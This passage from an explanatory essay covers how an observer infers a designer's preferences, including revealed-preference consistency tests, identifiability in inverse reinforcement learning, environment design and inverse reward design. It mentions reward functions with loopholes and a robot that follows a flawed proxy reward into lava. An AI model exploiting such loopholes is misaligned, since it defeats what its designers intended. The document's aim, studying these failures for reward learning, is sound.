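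Some consistent choices fit only preferences that probably nobody would defend. In *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025), 168 students each divided 50 budgets among three accounts, one of which would pay out, each with equal probability. Swapping the contents of two accounts therefore doesn't change the gamble, so it makes no sense to put more tokens in an expensive account than in a cheap one. The choices of 27 students satisfied GARP perfectly. When the researchers also required the utility function to treat the equally likely accounts alike, no student's choices fit perfectly.

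### Measuring an inconsistency

Since almost every long record contains some contradiction, economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. The *Afriat efficiency index* is the largest share *e* such that the contradictions disappear when each choice counts as a preference only over bundles costing up to *e* times the budget. In the testing example, the other week's tests take eight of the ten hours. For any *e* above 0.8, they still take less than the reduced budget of 10*e* hours, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 they take exactly the reduced budget, so neither choice reveals a strict preference, and the two choices are compatible if the designer values both combinations equally. The index is therefore 0.8.

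This means some utility function rates her choice each week at least as highly as anything she could have had for 80% of that week's hours. If that function describes what she wants, she wasted at most a fifth of her time in either week. But the index uses the function most favorable to her, so she may have wasted more, judged by what she actually wants.

The efficiency index depends on the worst contradiction in the record. If the designer made 48 other choices, all consistent with each other and with either of these two weeks, her index would still be 0.8. The Houtman-Maks index instead counts the fewest choices that an observer must discard to make the rest consistent. Here the observer must discard one, leaving 49 of 50. Someone with ten separate contradictions, each costing 1% of the budget, would have an efficiency index of 0.99 but would lose ten choices under the Houtman-Maks index.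 The count is therefore more useful to an observer who suspects a few serious slips, and the efficiency index is more useful to one who expects constant small imprecision. Neither measure identifies which of the designer's two weeks was the mistake.

### Recovering preferences from inconsistent choices

*Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2016) extends Afriat's theorem to inconsistent records. If an observer reduces the budgets enough to remove the contradictions, some utility function fits the remaining comparisons. However, Afriat's construction needs two parameters for every choice, which makes the result hard to interpret. Researchers usually assume a simple formula with a few parameters instead, and that formula may be wrong.

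The method that Halevy and colleagues recommend scores a candidate formula by how much of the budget the person would have wasted if the formula were correct. For each choice, the observer finds the bundle that uses the least budget among those the formula rates at least as highly as the one she chose. Suppose the formula is the total number of tests the designer runs. She ran six tests each week but could have run six of the quicker kind in six hours, so by this standard she wasted 40% of her time. Giving one kind of test more weight than the other would only increase the waste in the worse of the two weeks.

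A different formula counts double whichever kind of test she ran fewer of:

u = min(2·safety + speed, safety + 2·speed)

Both weeks' choices are worth eight by this formula, and the fastest way to reach eight takes eight hours. The waste falls to 20%, and Afriat's index shows that no utility function can reduce it further. So half of the 40% came from the designer's inconsistency and half from the assumption that the values of tests add up. Halevy and colleagues prove that this separation works in general. The smallest loss that any utility function achieves measures inconsistency, and the extra loss from using a particular family of formulas measures misspecification.

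The separation matters because a wrong formula can make a consistent person look confused. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case with three accounts. The second has a known one-third chance of paying out, and the first and third share the other two-thirds in unknown proportions. Someone buys more of the second account than of the others even when the first is cheaper, which suggests she thinks the first has less than a one-third chance. She does the same when the third is cheaper, which suggests she thinks the same about the third. Both beliefs can't be true, so an observer who assumes she acts on a single set of probabilities would call this an error. But neither purchase was affordable when she made the other, so the choices satisfy GARP, and a dislike of unknown odds can explain them.

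#### Do the recovered preferences predict new choices?

Economists more often fit a formula by minimizing the distance between the bundle it predicts and the bundle the person bought. Halevy and colleagues object that this ignores information, because the choice shows that the person prefers the bundle they bought to everything else they could afford, not only to the predicted bundle. They tested the two methods on 203 people. Each person first made a series of budget choices, and the researchers immediately used these to estimate the person's preferences by each method. They then offered that person pairs of options on which the two estimates disagreed.

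This is a more demanding test than the comparisons with judges' models, in which random weights often predicted as well as fitted ones. The two estimates predicted different choices in every pair, so if they were equally good, each would be right about half the time. The waste-based estimates were right in about 54% of pairs, and in 62.5% for people whose estimated preferences included some taste for risk. For some people, one method was right in more than two-thirds of their pairs, and for almost 60% of these people it was the waste-based method. The waste-based method therefore predicts better, but only slightly for most people.

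### Tests that are too easy to pass

A consistent record is evidence of stable preferences only if someone without them would probably have failed the test. The usual benchmark is a simulated person who picks a random point on each budget line. In the 2007 paper *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues simulated 25,000 such people for each of three record lengths.

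| Random choices per person | Perfectly consistent | Index above 0.95 | Index above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

Random behavior scores above 0.90 about half the time with ten choices, but almost never with 50. Economists call a test's ability to detect random behavior its *power*.

More choices make the test better at detecting inconsistency only if the budgets cross, meaning that each allows something the other does not. Suppose the designer had 24 hours in week 2 instead of ten, and the tests took as long as before. She could then have run any of week 1's combinations in week 2, but no combination that filled the 24 hours would have fit into week 1, so her two choices could never conflict. Shi and Knox's comparison questions can't reveal inconsistency either, because even random answers to them are perfectly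 consistent.

A record can also be long enough to test one claim but not another. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random, except that their choices fit a utility function that treated equally likely accounts alike. The researchers then tested whether the choices also fit expected utility theory, which is more restrictive. More than 80% of the simulated people scored above 0.9 with 50 choices between two accounts, but only slightly more than 20% did with 50 choices among three accounts.

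### How consistent people are

Choi, Fisman and colleagues gave 93 students and staff at Berkeley 50 budgets each. Participants divided tokens between two accounts, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out. Their average efficiency index was 0.937, while simulated random choosers averaged 0.60. Nine participants scored below 0.80, and the researchers considered their choices too inconsistent to use for estimating preferences.

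*Who is (more) rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) later gave 25 similar budgets to a representative sample of people in the Netherlands. Their average index was 0.881. The index can only stay the same or fall as choices are added, so this shorter test should have produced a higher average. The lower average suggests that the general population is less consistent than people at a university.

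Of the 168 students who chose among three accounts, 63% scored above 0.95, but only 16% were perfectly consistent. *Ever since Ellsberg* reports similar results when people don't know all the odds, with 13% of 154 participants perfectly consistent. So most people in these experiments behaved almost as if they were maximizing a single utility function, though few did so exactly.

#### Gaps and circles

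Inconsistent choices could come from intransitive preferences, which go in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They could also come from *incomplete* preferences, in which the person has no ranking for some pairs of options. This matters for inferring intent because a designer with intransitive preferences has a definite answer to each comparison, while one with incomplete preferences may have no answer to some comparisons for an observer to find.

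With only two goods, the test can't distinguish these explanations, because every cycle of contradictory choices includes two choices that directly contradict each other, as in the two weeks of testing. With three goods, a longer cycle can occur without any direct contradiction. Someone who has a definite preference between each pair of options never produces a direct contradiction, even if those preferences are circular.

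Dembo and colleagues found that every student who violated GARP made at least one pair of directly contradictory choices. For all but four of the 168, removing the direct contradictions required exactly the same budget reduction as removing every cycle. Circular preferences therefore can't explain these students' inconsistencies. Incomplete preferences might explain them, but so might ordinary slips, which also produce direct contradictions.

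### A trait of the person or of the task?

If consistency is a personal trait, an observer could measure it once and use the result to decide how much to trust all of a designer's decisions. The Dutch study supports the idea that it is a trait. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, and the researchers conclude that the test measures a decision-making ability that applies across domains.

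Chen and colleagues tested that conclusion more directly by comparing the same people's choices in an experiment and in a supermarket. They recruited 1,055 regular customers of a retail chain in southern China to make 22 choices between two risky accounts. They also used the chain's records to reconstruct how much meat and vegetables each person had bought in each of 24 months, and at what prices.

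The efficiency index, which measures how consistent a person's choices are, averaged 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but each person's two scores were essentially uncorrelated. The Houtman-Maks index and two other measures gave the same result.

Chen and colleagues also recalculated each person's index after shuffling that person's own spending shares among the same budgets. In the experiment, 77% of people scored significantly higher than their shuffled records, but in the supermarket only 23% did. So although the average scores were similar in the two settings, most shoppers' high scores were not evidence that they were responding to prices consistently.

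Scores were more closely related when the tasks were alike. In a second experiment with 302 customers, people who made consistent choices about risk also tended to be consistent when dividing money with a stranger (a correlation of 0.41) and when choosing between ham and tomatoes (0.31). All three tasks used a similar screen, which may have encouraged people to apply the same rules. For instance, 45% of those who chose near-equal splits in the risk task also chose them in the sharing task, compared with 20% of the others.

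#### How reliable the scores are

These correlations are hard to interpret if the scores are unreliable. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined this in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. When the same people took a test twice, or when the researchers split one test in half, the reliability of the efficiency index ranged from 0.18 to 0.63. Changing only the on-screen layout of the choices also changed who scored well. In the larger of two experiments on this, agreement between three layouts of the same sharing task was about 0.4.

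The main reason seems to be that people differ little in how consistent they are. Most were highly consistent, and the group's average score predicted a person's next score about twice as well as their own previous score did. Letting participants revise some of their choices did not make them more consistent, though this doesn't show whether people regard their contradictions as mistakes. A gap of five months made little difference to reliability, so there may be a small stable trait that these tests measure poorly.

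Poor measurement alone probably doesn't explain why the laboratory and supermarket scores were unrelated. The highest correlation to expect between two imperfect scores is roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the laboratory score has a reliability of 0.5, and the supermarket score about 0.15, which is roughly how well one two-year period predicted another, the limit is 0.27. A correlation of that size would be easy to detect in a sample of 1,055 people. The calculation is rough because the laboratory figure comes from other experiments, but it suggests that consistency depends largely on the task. Observers should therefore measure a designer's consistency in the kind of decision they want to learn from.

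The test also ignored changes in shoppers' circumstances. Chen and colleagues found that combining a person's spring purchases with their autumn or winter purchases lowered the index slightly more than combining random months did. In spring, people gave more weight to vegetables, perhaps because most vegetables are freshest then. Someone who follows the same seasonal pattern every year can have stable preferences and still fail a test that treats all months alike.

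## Why varied situations reveal more than repeated ones

A designer's decisions can pass every consistency test and still fit many different aims, and seeing more decisions of the same kind rarely settles which aim is hers. This is harder to settle when decisions come in sequences, because each action brings its own reward and also affects which situation comes next. If an observer watched the designer steer a robot through one building long enough to learn exactly how often she takes each action in each state, infinitely many reward functions would still explain her behavior.

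Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to square x. Square x may be the only one with a reward, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Watching the agent in the same maze again can't distinguish these explanations, but moving the walls can. In one new maze, the agent's path shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which roughly indicates how the two rewards compare.

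Amin and Singh distinguish this ambiguity from a harmless one. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment, so an observer doesn't need to tell such rewards apart. The ambiguity that matters is between rewards that lead to the same behavior in the environments seen so far but would lead to different behavior elsewhere.

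If an AI system will only work in the same building, it can copy the designer's policy and ignore her reward. Predicting what she would do under new conditions is harder. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a similar problem in economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax had changed so little that past data could not show how people would respond to a lower one. So economists inferred people's preferences about cars and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates.

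### One free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They assume that the person follows the logit rule, but applies it to the long-run value of each action instead of its immediate reward. (This is the best policy for someone who maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying her actions.) The long-run value of action *a* in state *s* is

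Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here f is the reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and continuing from there. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the next step relative to the current one. Under the logit rule, she takes action *a* with probability π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), where λ is one divided by the rationality parameter β. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

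f(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right side of the formula except V. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever number the observer chooses as V for each state, the formula returns a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. Counting gives the same result. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward consists of *nk* numbers, but the policy provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves *n* of the reward's numbers free.

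Suppose a robot is in room A or room B, and at each step the designer tells it to stay or to switch rooms. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. From either room, she has an 80% chance of choosing the action that puts the robot in room A. The table shows two of the rewards that fit these choices.

| Room and action | Reward if V is 0 in both rooms | Reward if V is 1.54 in A and 0 in B |
|---|---|---|
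| A, stay | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| A, switch | −1.61 | −0.07 |
| B, stay | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| B, switch | −0.22 | −1.61 |

In the first reward, the designer gains 1.39 from any action that sends the robot to room A, wherever the robot is now. In the second, each step in room A is worth 1.54 more than a step in room B, whatever the action. The rewards differ in whether the designer gains when the robot heads to the room or once it is there. Researchers call this kind of change *potential shaping*. In a fixed environment, it is the only change to a reward that leaves the behavior the same, apart from changes in situations that have no chance of occurring. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions.

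### A second discount factor or environment

Now suppose that the same designer directs a robot with a worse battery. We can interpret the discount factor as the chance that the task continues for another step, which here falls to 0.5. If she has the first reward, she will still choose the action leading to room A 80% of the time, because the payment is immediate. If she has the second, the payment comes a step later and now counts for less, so she will choose that action only 68% of the time. We can therefore tell the two rewards apart by observing her choices for this robot, though we couldn't by observing any number of her choices for the first.

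Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for when this works. The reward is the same in both situations, so Cao and colleagues' formula must give the same f for every state and action from either policy. This gives one equation for each pair of state and action. The unknowns are the values of the |S| states in each of the two situations, so there are 2|S| unknowns.

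To see how many of the equations are independent, write the transition probabilities for each action *a* as a matrix, T¹ₐ in the first environment and T²ₐ in the second. Then put the blocks

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

on top of one another, one for each action, where I is the identity matrix. The *rank* of the result is the number of independent equations. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. The missing equation corresponds to the constant, which no behavior reveals.

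Cao and colleagues had already stated an equivalent condition, but it was hard to check. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains it in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward one way for the first environment and another way for the second can produce the same altered reward in both.

The test is simpler when only the discount factor changes. The observer subtracts the transition matrix of every other action from that of the first action and stacks the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank |S| − 1. In the two-room example, the matrix for "stay" has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the matrix for "switch" has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second row is the negative of the first, so the rank is 1. This equals |S| − 1 for two states,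 so any two different discount factors are enough.

If someone locks the door, both actions leave the robot where it is, so the two matrices are identical and their difference has rank 0. The designer's choices still show which command she prefers to give in each room, but they can't show which room she prefers, whatever the discount factor, because neither command affects where the robot goes.

The condition is often easy to meet in simulations. Rolland and colleagues generated pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. In a grid of 100 squares, raising the chance that a random move replaced the intended one from 20% to 40% was enough to meet the condition.

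Real observers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make a matrix appear to have a higher rank than it has. Rolland and colleagues therefore also calculate how clearly the estimated matrix must pass the test before the observer can trust the result. The observer must also know λ, which is a much harder requirement to meet.

### Variables that no action affects

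Some parts of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state that includes an *exogenous variable*, one whose next value depends only on its current value. If the weather is such a variable, we can add five points to the designer's reward for every rainy day without changing her decisions. Her actions don't affect the weather, so every policy gains the same amount on average. An observer may therefore learn how she wants a robot to behave in the rain, but can't learn whether she likes rainy days.

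This ignorance is harmless as long as no one can control the variable, but it could matter if an AI system later gains control of it. For example, a delivery robot can't affect how crowded its building is, but a system that schedules the building's meetings can. Decisions about the robot's routes would be poor evidence of how crowded the designer wants the building to be.

An observer may still be able to predict good behavior in a new environment without identifying the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when watching the agent in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction. The reward was never identifiable, but once the agent had been observed under four wind patterns, any reward that fit its behavior also produced the best policy under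 new patterns.

They found something similar in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons it can't control. Two environments with different amounts of variation gave a rank of 552, but identifying the rewards required a rank of 799. The rewards that fit were still good enough to predict the firm's behavior in a third environment with much more variation.

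Assumptions about the form of the reward can also supply the missing information. When the researchers assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly. That was the true form in their simulation, but a real observer might assume the wrong one.

### Several "experts" with one reward

Rolland and colleagues describe their data as coming from multiple experts, who all have the same reward and differ only in their environments and discount factors. The researchers note that one person who adapts to a changing environment would serve just as well. Their result therefore applies to inferring one stable design intent from several situations, not to combining the views of people who disagree.

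The equations may have an exact solution even when this assumption is false. In the two-room example, suppose one person has a discount factor of 0.9 and values each step in room A at 1.54 more than a step in room B. Another has a discount factor of 0.5 and values each step in room B at 1.54 more than a step in room A. An observer who assumes they share a reward will find one that fits both of them perfectly. It gives 5.39 for each step in room A and 3.47 for every action that sends the robot to room B.

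Neither person wants anything like that. The same thing could happen with a single designer who changed her mind between the two situations. With only two actions per state, there is little to check, but more actions would add equations without adding unknowns, so a contradiction would be more likely to appear.

### When the learner chooses the tasks

If variety is useful, an AI system might learn faster by choosing the situations in which it observes the designer. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who faces a series of tasks. Her reward in each task is the sum of θ, which stays the same across tasks and which the system doesn't know, and R, which is specific to the task and which the system does know. In a parking task, for example, R could reward getting the car into the space, while θ would penalize boxing in the neighboring cars.

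Suppose first that the system can set up any task. In every state, it lets the person choose permanently between staying there and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero. She will stay in state *s* only if θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero. Her choice shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s), and the system can pick R(s) to compare θ(s) with any value.

This allows a binary search. Suppose θ(s) is 0.3 and the starting range is −1 to 1. The system first sets R(s) to 0. She stays, so θ(s) is between 0 and 1. It then sets R(s) to −0.5, she leaves, and the range becomes 0 to 0.5. Each task halves the range, so after eight tasks its width is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. The system can test every state in the same task, so eight tasks narrow the reward for every state to within 0.01, however many states there are.

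This assumes that the person never makes a mistake. As with Shi and Knox's comparison questions, later answers wouldn't correct a wrong one.

#### When it does not choose

Designers rarely get to work through a series of tasks invented to reveal what they want. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen to be unhelpful. No method is then guaranteed to find the reward, since the same task might repeat forever. But a method can limit how many mistakes the system makes.

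Their method represents the remaining uncertainty about the reward as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each of the reward's *d* unknown numbers. In every task, the system acts as if the reward at the ellipsoid's center were the true one. If its behavior falls short of the best possible by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates what she wanted.

The demonstration scores higher than the system's behavior on her true reward, but no higher on the reward at the center, because the system had already picked the best behavior for that reward. A flat cut through the center therefore leaves the true reward on a known side. The system discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains what is left.

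Each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, which is about 4% when *d* is 10. The cuts never remove rewards that are very close to the true one, so the volume can't shrink forever. This limits the number of mistakes to

2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

which grows in the order of d² log(d/ε). With ten unknown numbers and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes, even if the tasks never end. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method makes a number of mistakes in the order of d log(1/ε). The eight-task result had no such dependence on *d*, so a system that can't choose its tasks may need many more demonstrations.

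The limit is on the number of mistakes, not the number of tasks. If similar tasks keep arriving, the system will make few mistakes and learn little about the reward. A long period without corrections is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned what its designer wants, unless the tasks were varied. The evidence is weaker still if she misses some mistakes, because the method requires her to notice every one.

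### Selecting informative environments

An observer may be able to choose among existing environments but not create new ones. An environment is informative if something varies in it that did not vary before. Suppose the route designer also cares about noise, but every route in her building is equally noisy. Her choices there cannot show how much noise matters to her. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a second environment allows differences between outcomes that no combination of differences in the first could produce, some wrong reward will fit all possible feedback from the first environment and fail in the second.

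How ambiguous the rewards remain depends heavily on the layout. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a six-square grid and worked out which rewards were still possible after an observer had seen every optimal demonstration. Some layouts left only a narrow range of rewards, while others left a large part of the reward space.

Amin and Singh's method picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of possible rewards in the worst case. They tested an approximate version in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The observer could only add walls. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27 when the method chose the mazes, and 0.97 with the better of two ways of picking them at random. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings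 gave an error above 5.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a different rule. They choose the environment in which they expect their current estimate of the reward to perform worst, compared with the other rewards still plausible. In one of their mazes, an expert avoids lava and walks to the nearest of three goals. An observer who always sees the same maze learns about only one goal. After watching the expert in three mazes chosen by the rule, the observer had located all three goals and most of the lava. Random mazes, some of which were impossible to solve and revealed nothing, did not achieve this.

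They also tested the approach on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. They trained every method on 50 demonstrations, then measured its performance in environments that none of the demonstrations came from. In the table, 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is a random policy's. The last column is for a system that copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying in one environment |
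|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning from several environments was better than learning from one in every task, though only marginally for random maze environments. Carefully choosing the environments clearly helped in two tasks but made little difference in the others. For the swimming robot, copying the demonstrations worked better than inferring a reward, apparently because the same movements worked well in all the environments. In the maze, extra demonstrations from a single environment brought no significant improvement, while performance with carefully chosen environments kept rising until about 25 demonstrations.

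#### Choosing environments, then questions

Larian and colleagues' method starts by listing every distinct constraint on the reward that feedback in the available environments could provide. It then picks the environment that covers the most constraints, and keeps adding the one that covers the most of those remaining until all are covered. Finally, it picks individual pieces of feedback within the selected environments in the same way.

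The researchers tested this on 50 simple grids and 50 grids containing lava, holding out ten of each for testing. They measured *regret*, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. On the simple test grids, the method's regret was zero with every kind of feedback. On the lava test grids, it was close to zero. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random led to higher regret on both.

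The method also needed fewer environments. With demonstrations, it used an average of 4.3 simple grids and 5.5 lava grids, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random selection. It did less well when the only feedback was switching the robot off. In the lava grids, average regret was 0.188 with these emergency stops, compared with zero for the other kinds of feedback.

These figures show what is possible under ideal conditions. The method relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, whereas an observer trying to infer a designer's intent has to choose environments without knowing the answer. The environments were also small, and the outcome of each action was certain.

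### What different kinds of feedback reveal

The kind of feedback also affects how quickly the possibilities narrow. Suppose the route designer can choose between 8 minutes at 1 metre, 10 minutes at 2 metres and 14 minutes at 3 metres. If she demonstrates the 10-minute route, she shows that she prefers it to both others, so *w* is between 2 and 4. Learning this from comparisons took two questions. A demonstration in a larger environment can rule out many alternatives at every step, if the observer is right about which alternatives she considered.

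A demonstration reveals only the designer's best option, not how she would rank the two routes she rejected. If an observer asks her to compare those two, and she prefers 14 minutes at 3 metres to 8 minutes at 1 metre, then *w* must be at least 3. Repeating the demonstration would never have revealed this. Comparisons can eventually rank every pair of possible outcomes, including pairs in which both outcomes are far from ideal.

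Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons leave fewer possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. The proof assumes the other kinds of feedback don't already imply every ranking. Corrections are more limited because they compare only behavior that starts from the same state. An emergency stop compares stopping with continuing along one path, so it provides no information about features that never appear on that path.

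In one small grid, the researchers measured the share of possible rewards that remained after one to 20 pieces of randomly chosen feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every point, and even one ruled out most of the possibilities. Comparisons left a much larger share at first and came close to demonstrations only after about 15. Corrections and emergency stops soon added little, because each new one tended to repeat what earlier ones had shown.

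The ranking of feedback types can also depend on how the feedback is chosen. When Larian and colleagues chose feedback at random in the lava grids, emergency stops led to lower regret than comparisons. The stops tended to happen just before the robot entered lava, which carried by far the largest penalty, while two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

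## Combining several reward functions written by one designer

Unlike a demonstration or a comparison, a reward function gives a number to every outcome, including those the designer never thought about. But she can check the resulting behavior in only a few environments, so many of those numbers may have little to do with what she wants. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced AI developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions, and a new one deserves distrust even after extensive testing. An observer can still learn from a flawed reward function, and more from several, by asking what each one achieved in the environment the designer had in mind.

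### Where the designer tested the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain inverse reward design with the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to cross only dirt and grass, so her reward function favors fast routes and penalizes grass. Later the robot comes across lava. Her function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that maximizes the function drives straight in.

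Her test map had no lava, so a function with a huge lava penalty would have produced exactly the same behavior there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Inverse reward design assumes only that a designer is more likely to write a function if it leads to behavior she likes in the environment she is designing for. When the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps and of grass squares, the logit choice rule gives

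P(proxy | w) = exp(β · w·φ(proxy)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β · w·φ(proxy′))

Here w is a candidate for the true weights. φ(proxy) is the feature totals of the robot's behavior under the proxy in that environment, so w·φ(proxy) is the true reward that behavior earns if w is correct. The sum runs over every proxy she could have written, and β represents how good she is at choosing among them. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a posterior over w.

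Suppose each step loses one point and the test map has two routes to the gold. One takes six steps, two of them on grass, and the other takes eight steps on dirt. For simplicity, the engineer can write only two reward functions, one leading to each route, and she writes the one that leads to the dirt route. If grass has no extra penalty, the dirt route is worth two points less than the other, and with β = 1 she would write this function 12% of the time. If each grass square has a three-point extra penalty, the dirt route is worth four points more, and she would write it 98% of the time. An observer who initially considered both possibilities equally likely now assigns 89% probability to the three-point penalty.

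Suppose the observer also started out unsure whether a lava square is worth −10 or +10 points. Neither route crosses lava, so its weight is multiplied by zero in every term. Both values therefore keep a probability of 50%, even though the engineer's function is strong evidence about grass.

#### The cost of the normalizing term

Z(w) prevents the observer from favoring candidates that give a high reward to everything. Such a candidate would make the engineer's function look good, but no better than any other function. Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation because the observer has to work out how the robot would behave under every function the engineer could have written, and there may be infinitely many.

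Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of reward functions. The other sums over the paths the robot could take, which amounts to treating the written function as β demonstrations of the behavior it produces. The more skilled the observer believes the designer is, the larger β is.

#### Acting on the posterior

A robot that maximizes its average reward under the posterior would drive through lava as readily as before, because the possible rewards of −10 and +10 for lava average to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the path with the best worst-case reward across a sample of candidate reward functions, which rules out lava.

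The worst case depends on a reference point, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what the designer wants. If an action's features are all zero, its worst case is also zero, and the robot would pick it over any action that even one candidate reward function rates below zero. In tests, the best reference point was the average behavior in the training environment.

In small simulated maps, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the written function literally. It worked even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target.

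The cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would also stay away from a second, larger pot of gold. The reward function contains no information about either lava or the second pot, so reasoning about it more carefully can't fix this. The observer needs to see more of the designer's decisions.

### One reward function for each environment

Designers usually tune a single function until it works in every test environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, propose that the designer write a separate function for each environment. Each is then evidence about the same true reward, and the observer multiplies the likelihoods:

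P(w | proxy₁, …, proxyₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(proxy₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(proxyₙ | w, Mₙ)

where Mᵢ is the environment for which she wrote proxyᵢ.

Suppose the route designer writes one reward function for an office and another for a hospital. At first, the observer considers three possible true rewards equally likely.

| Possible true reward | Likelihood of the office function | Likelihood of the hospital function | Product | Posterior |
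|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly speed | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Balanced | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Mostly distance from people | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.32, gives the posterior. The balanced reward is now the most probable, whereas the office function alone would have favored "mostly speed", at 60%.

Multiplying the likelihoods is different from averaging the numbers she wrote. For a warehouse with no people, she might write a function that counts only minutes. Averaging it with the hospital function would halve the weight on distance from people. Multiplying the likelihoods does not change that weight, because no function she could have written for that warehouse would affect the robot's distance from people.

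#### The user studies

Ratner and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In one, 30 people adjusted sliders to set the value of different types of terrain in five grid worlds. In the other, 60 people did the same for a robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both writing one reward function for all the environments and writing a separate one for each.

Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid worlds, participants also rated it higher for speed and ease of use, with an average of 5.49 compared with 2.35 for joint design. Everyone in that study did the separate task first, so practice can't explain the result and may have favored joint design.

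Some of the benefit might come from treating the functions as evidence, not from writing them separately. The researchers tested this by also applying inverse reward design to the jointly written functions. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, but separate design still led to significantly less regret in both studies. Dividing the task appears to produce better evidence, probably because people make fewer mistakes when they have fewer trade-offs to consider at once.

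#### When the advantage shrinks

In three further grid-world studies with 80 people each, separate design took 25.7% less time on average and led to 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each environment was easy by itself but a reward function that worked in all of them was hard to find. When only a few functions produced the right behavior in each environment, the reduction in regret was smaller and not statistically significant.

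However, those difficult environments led to less regret overall. If few reward functions produce the right behavior, one that does is probably close to the true reward. So the environments where a designer's decisions reveal the most may also be the ones where she finds it hardest to decide.

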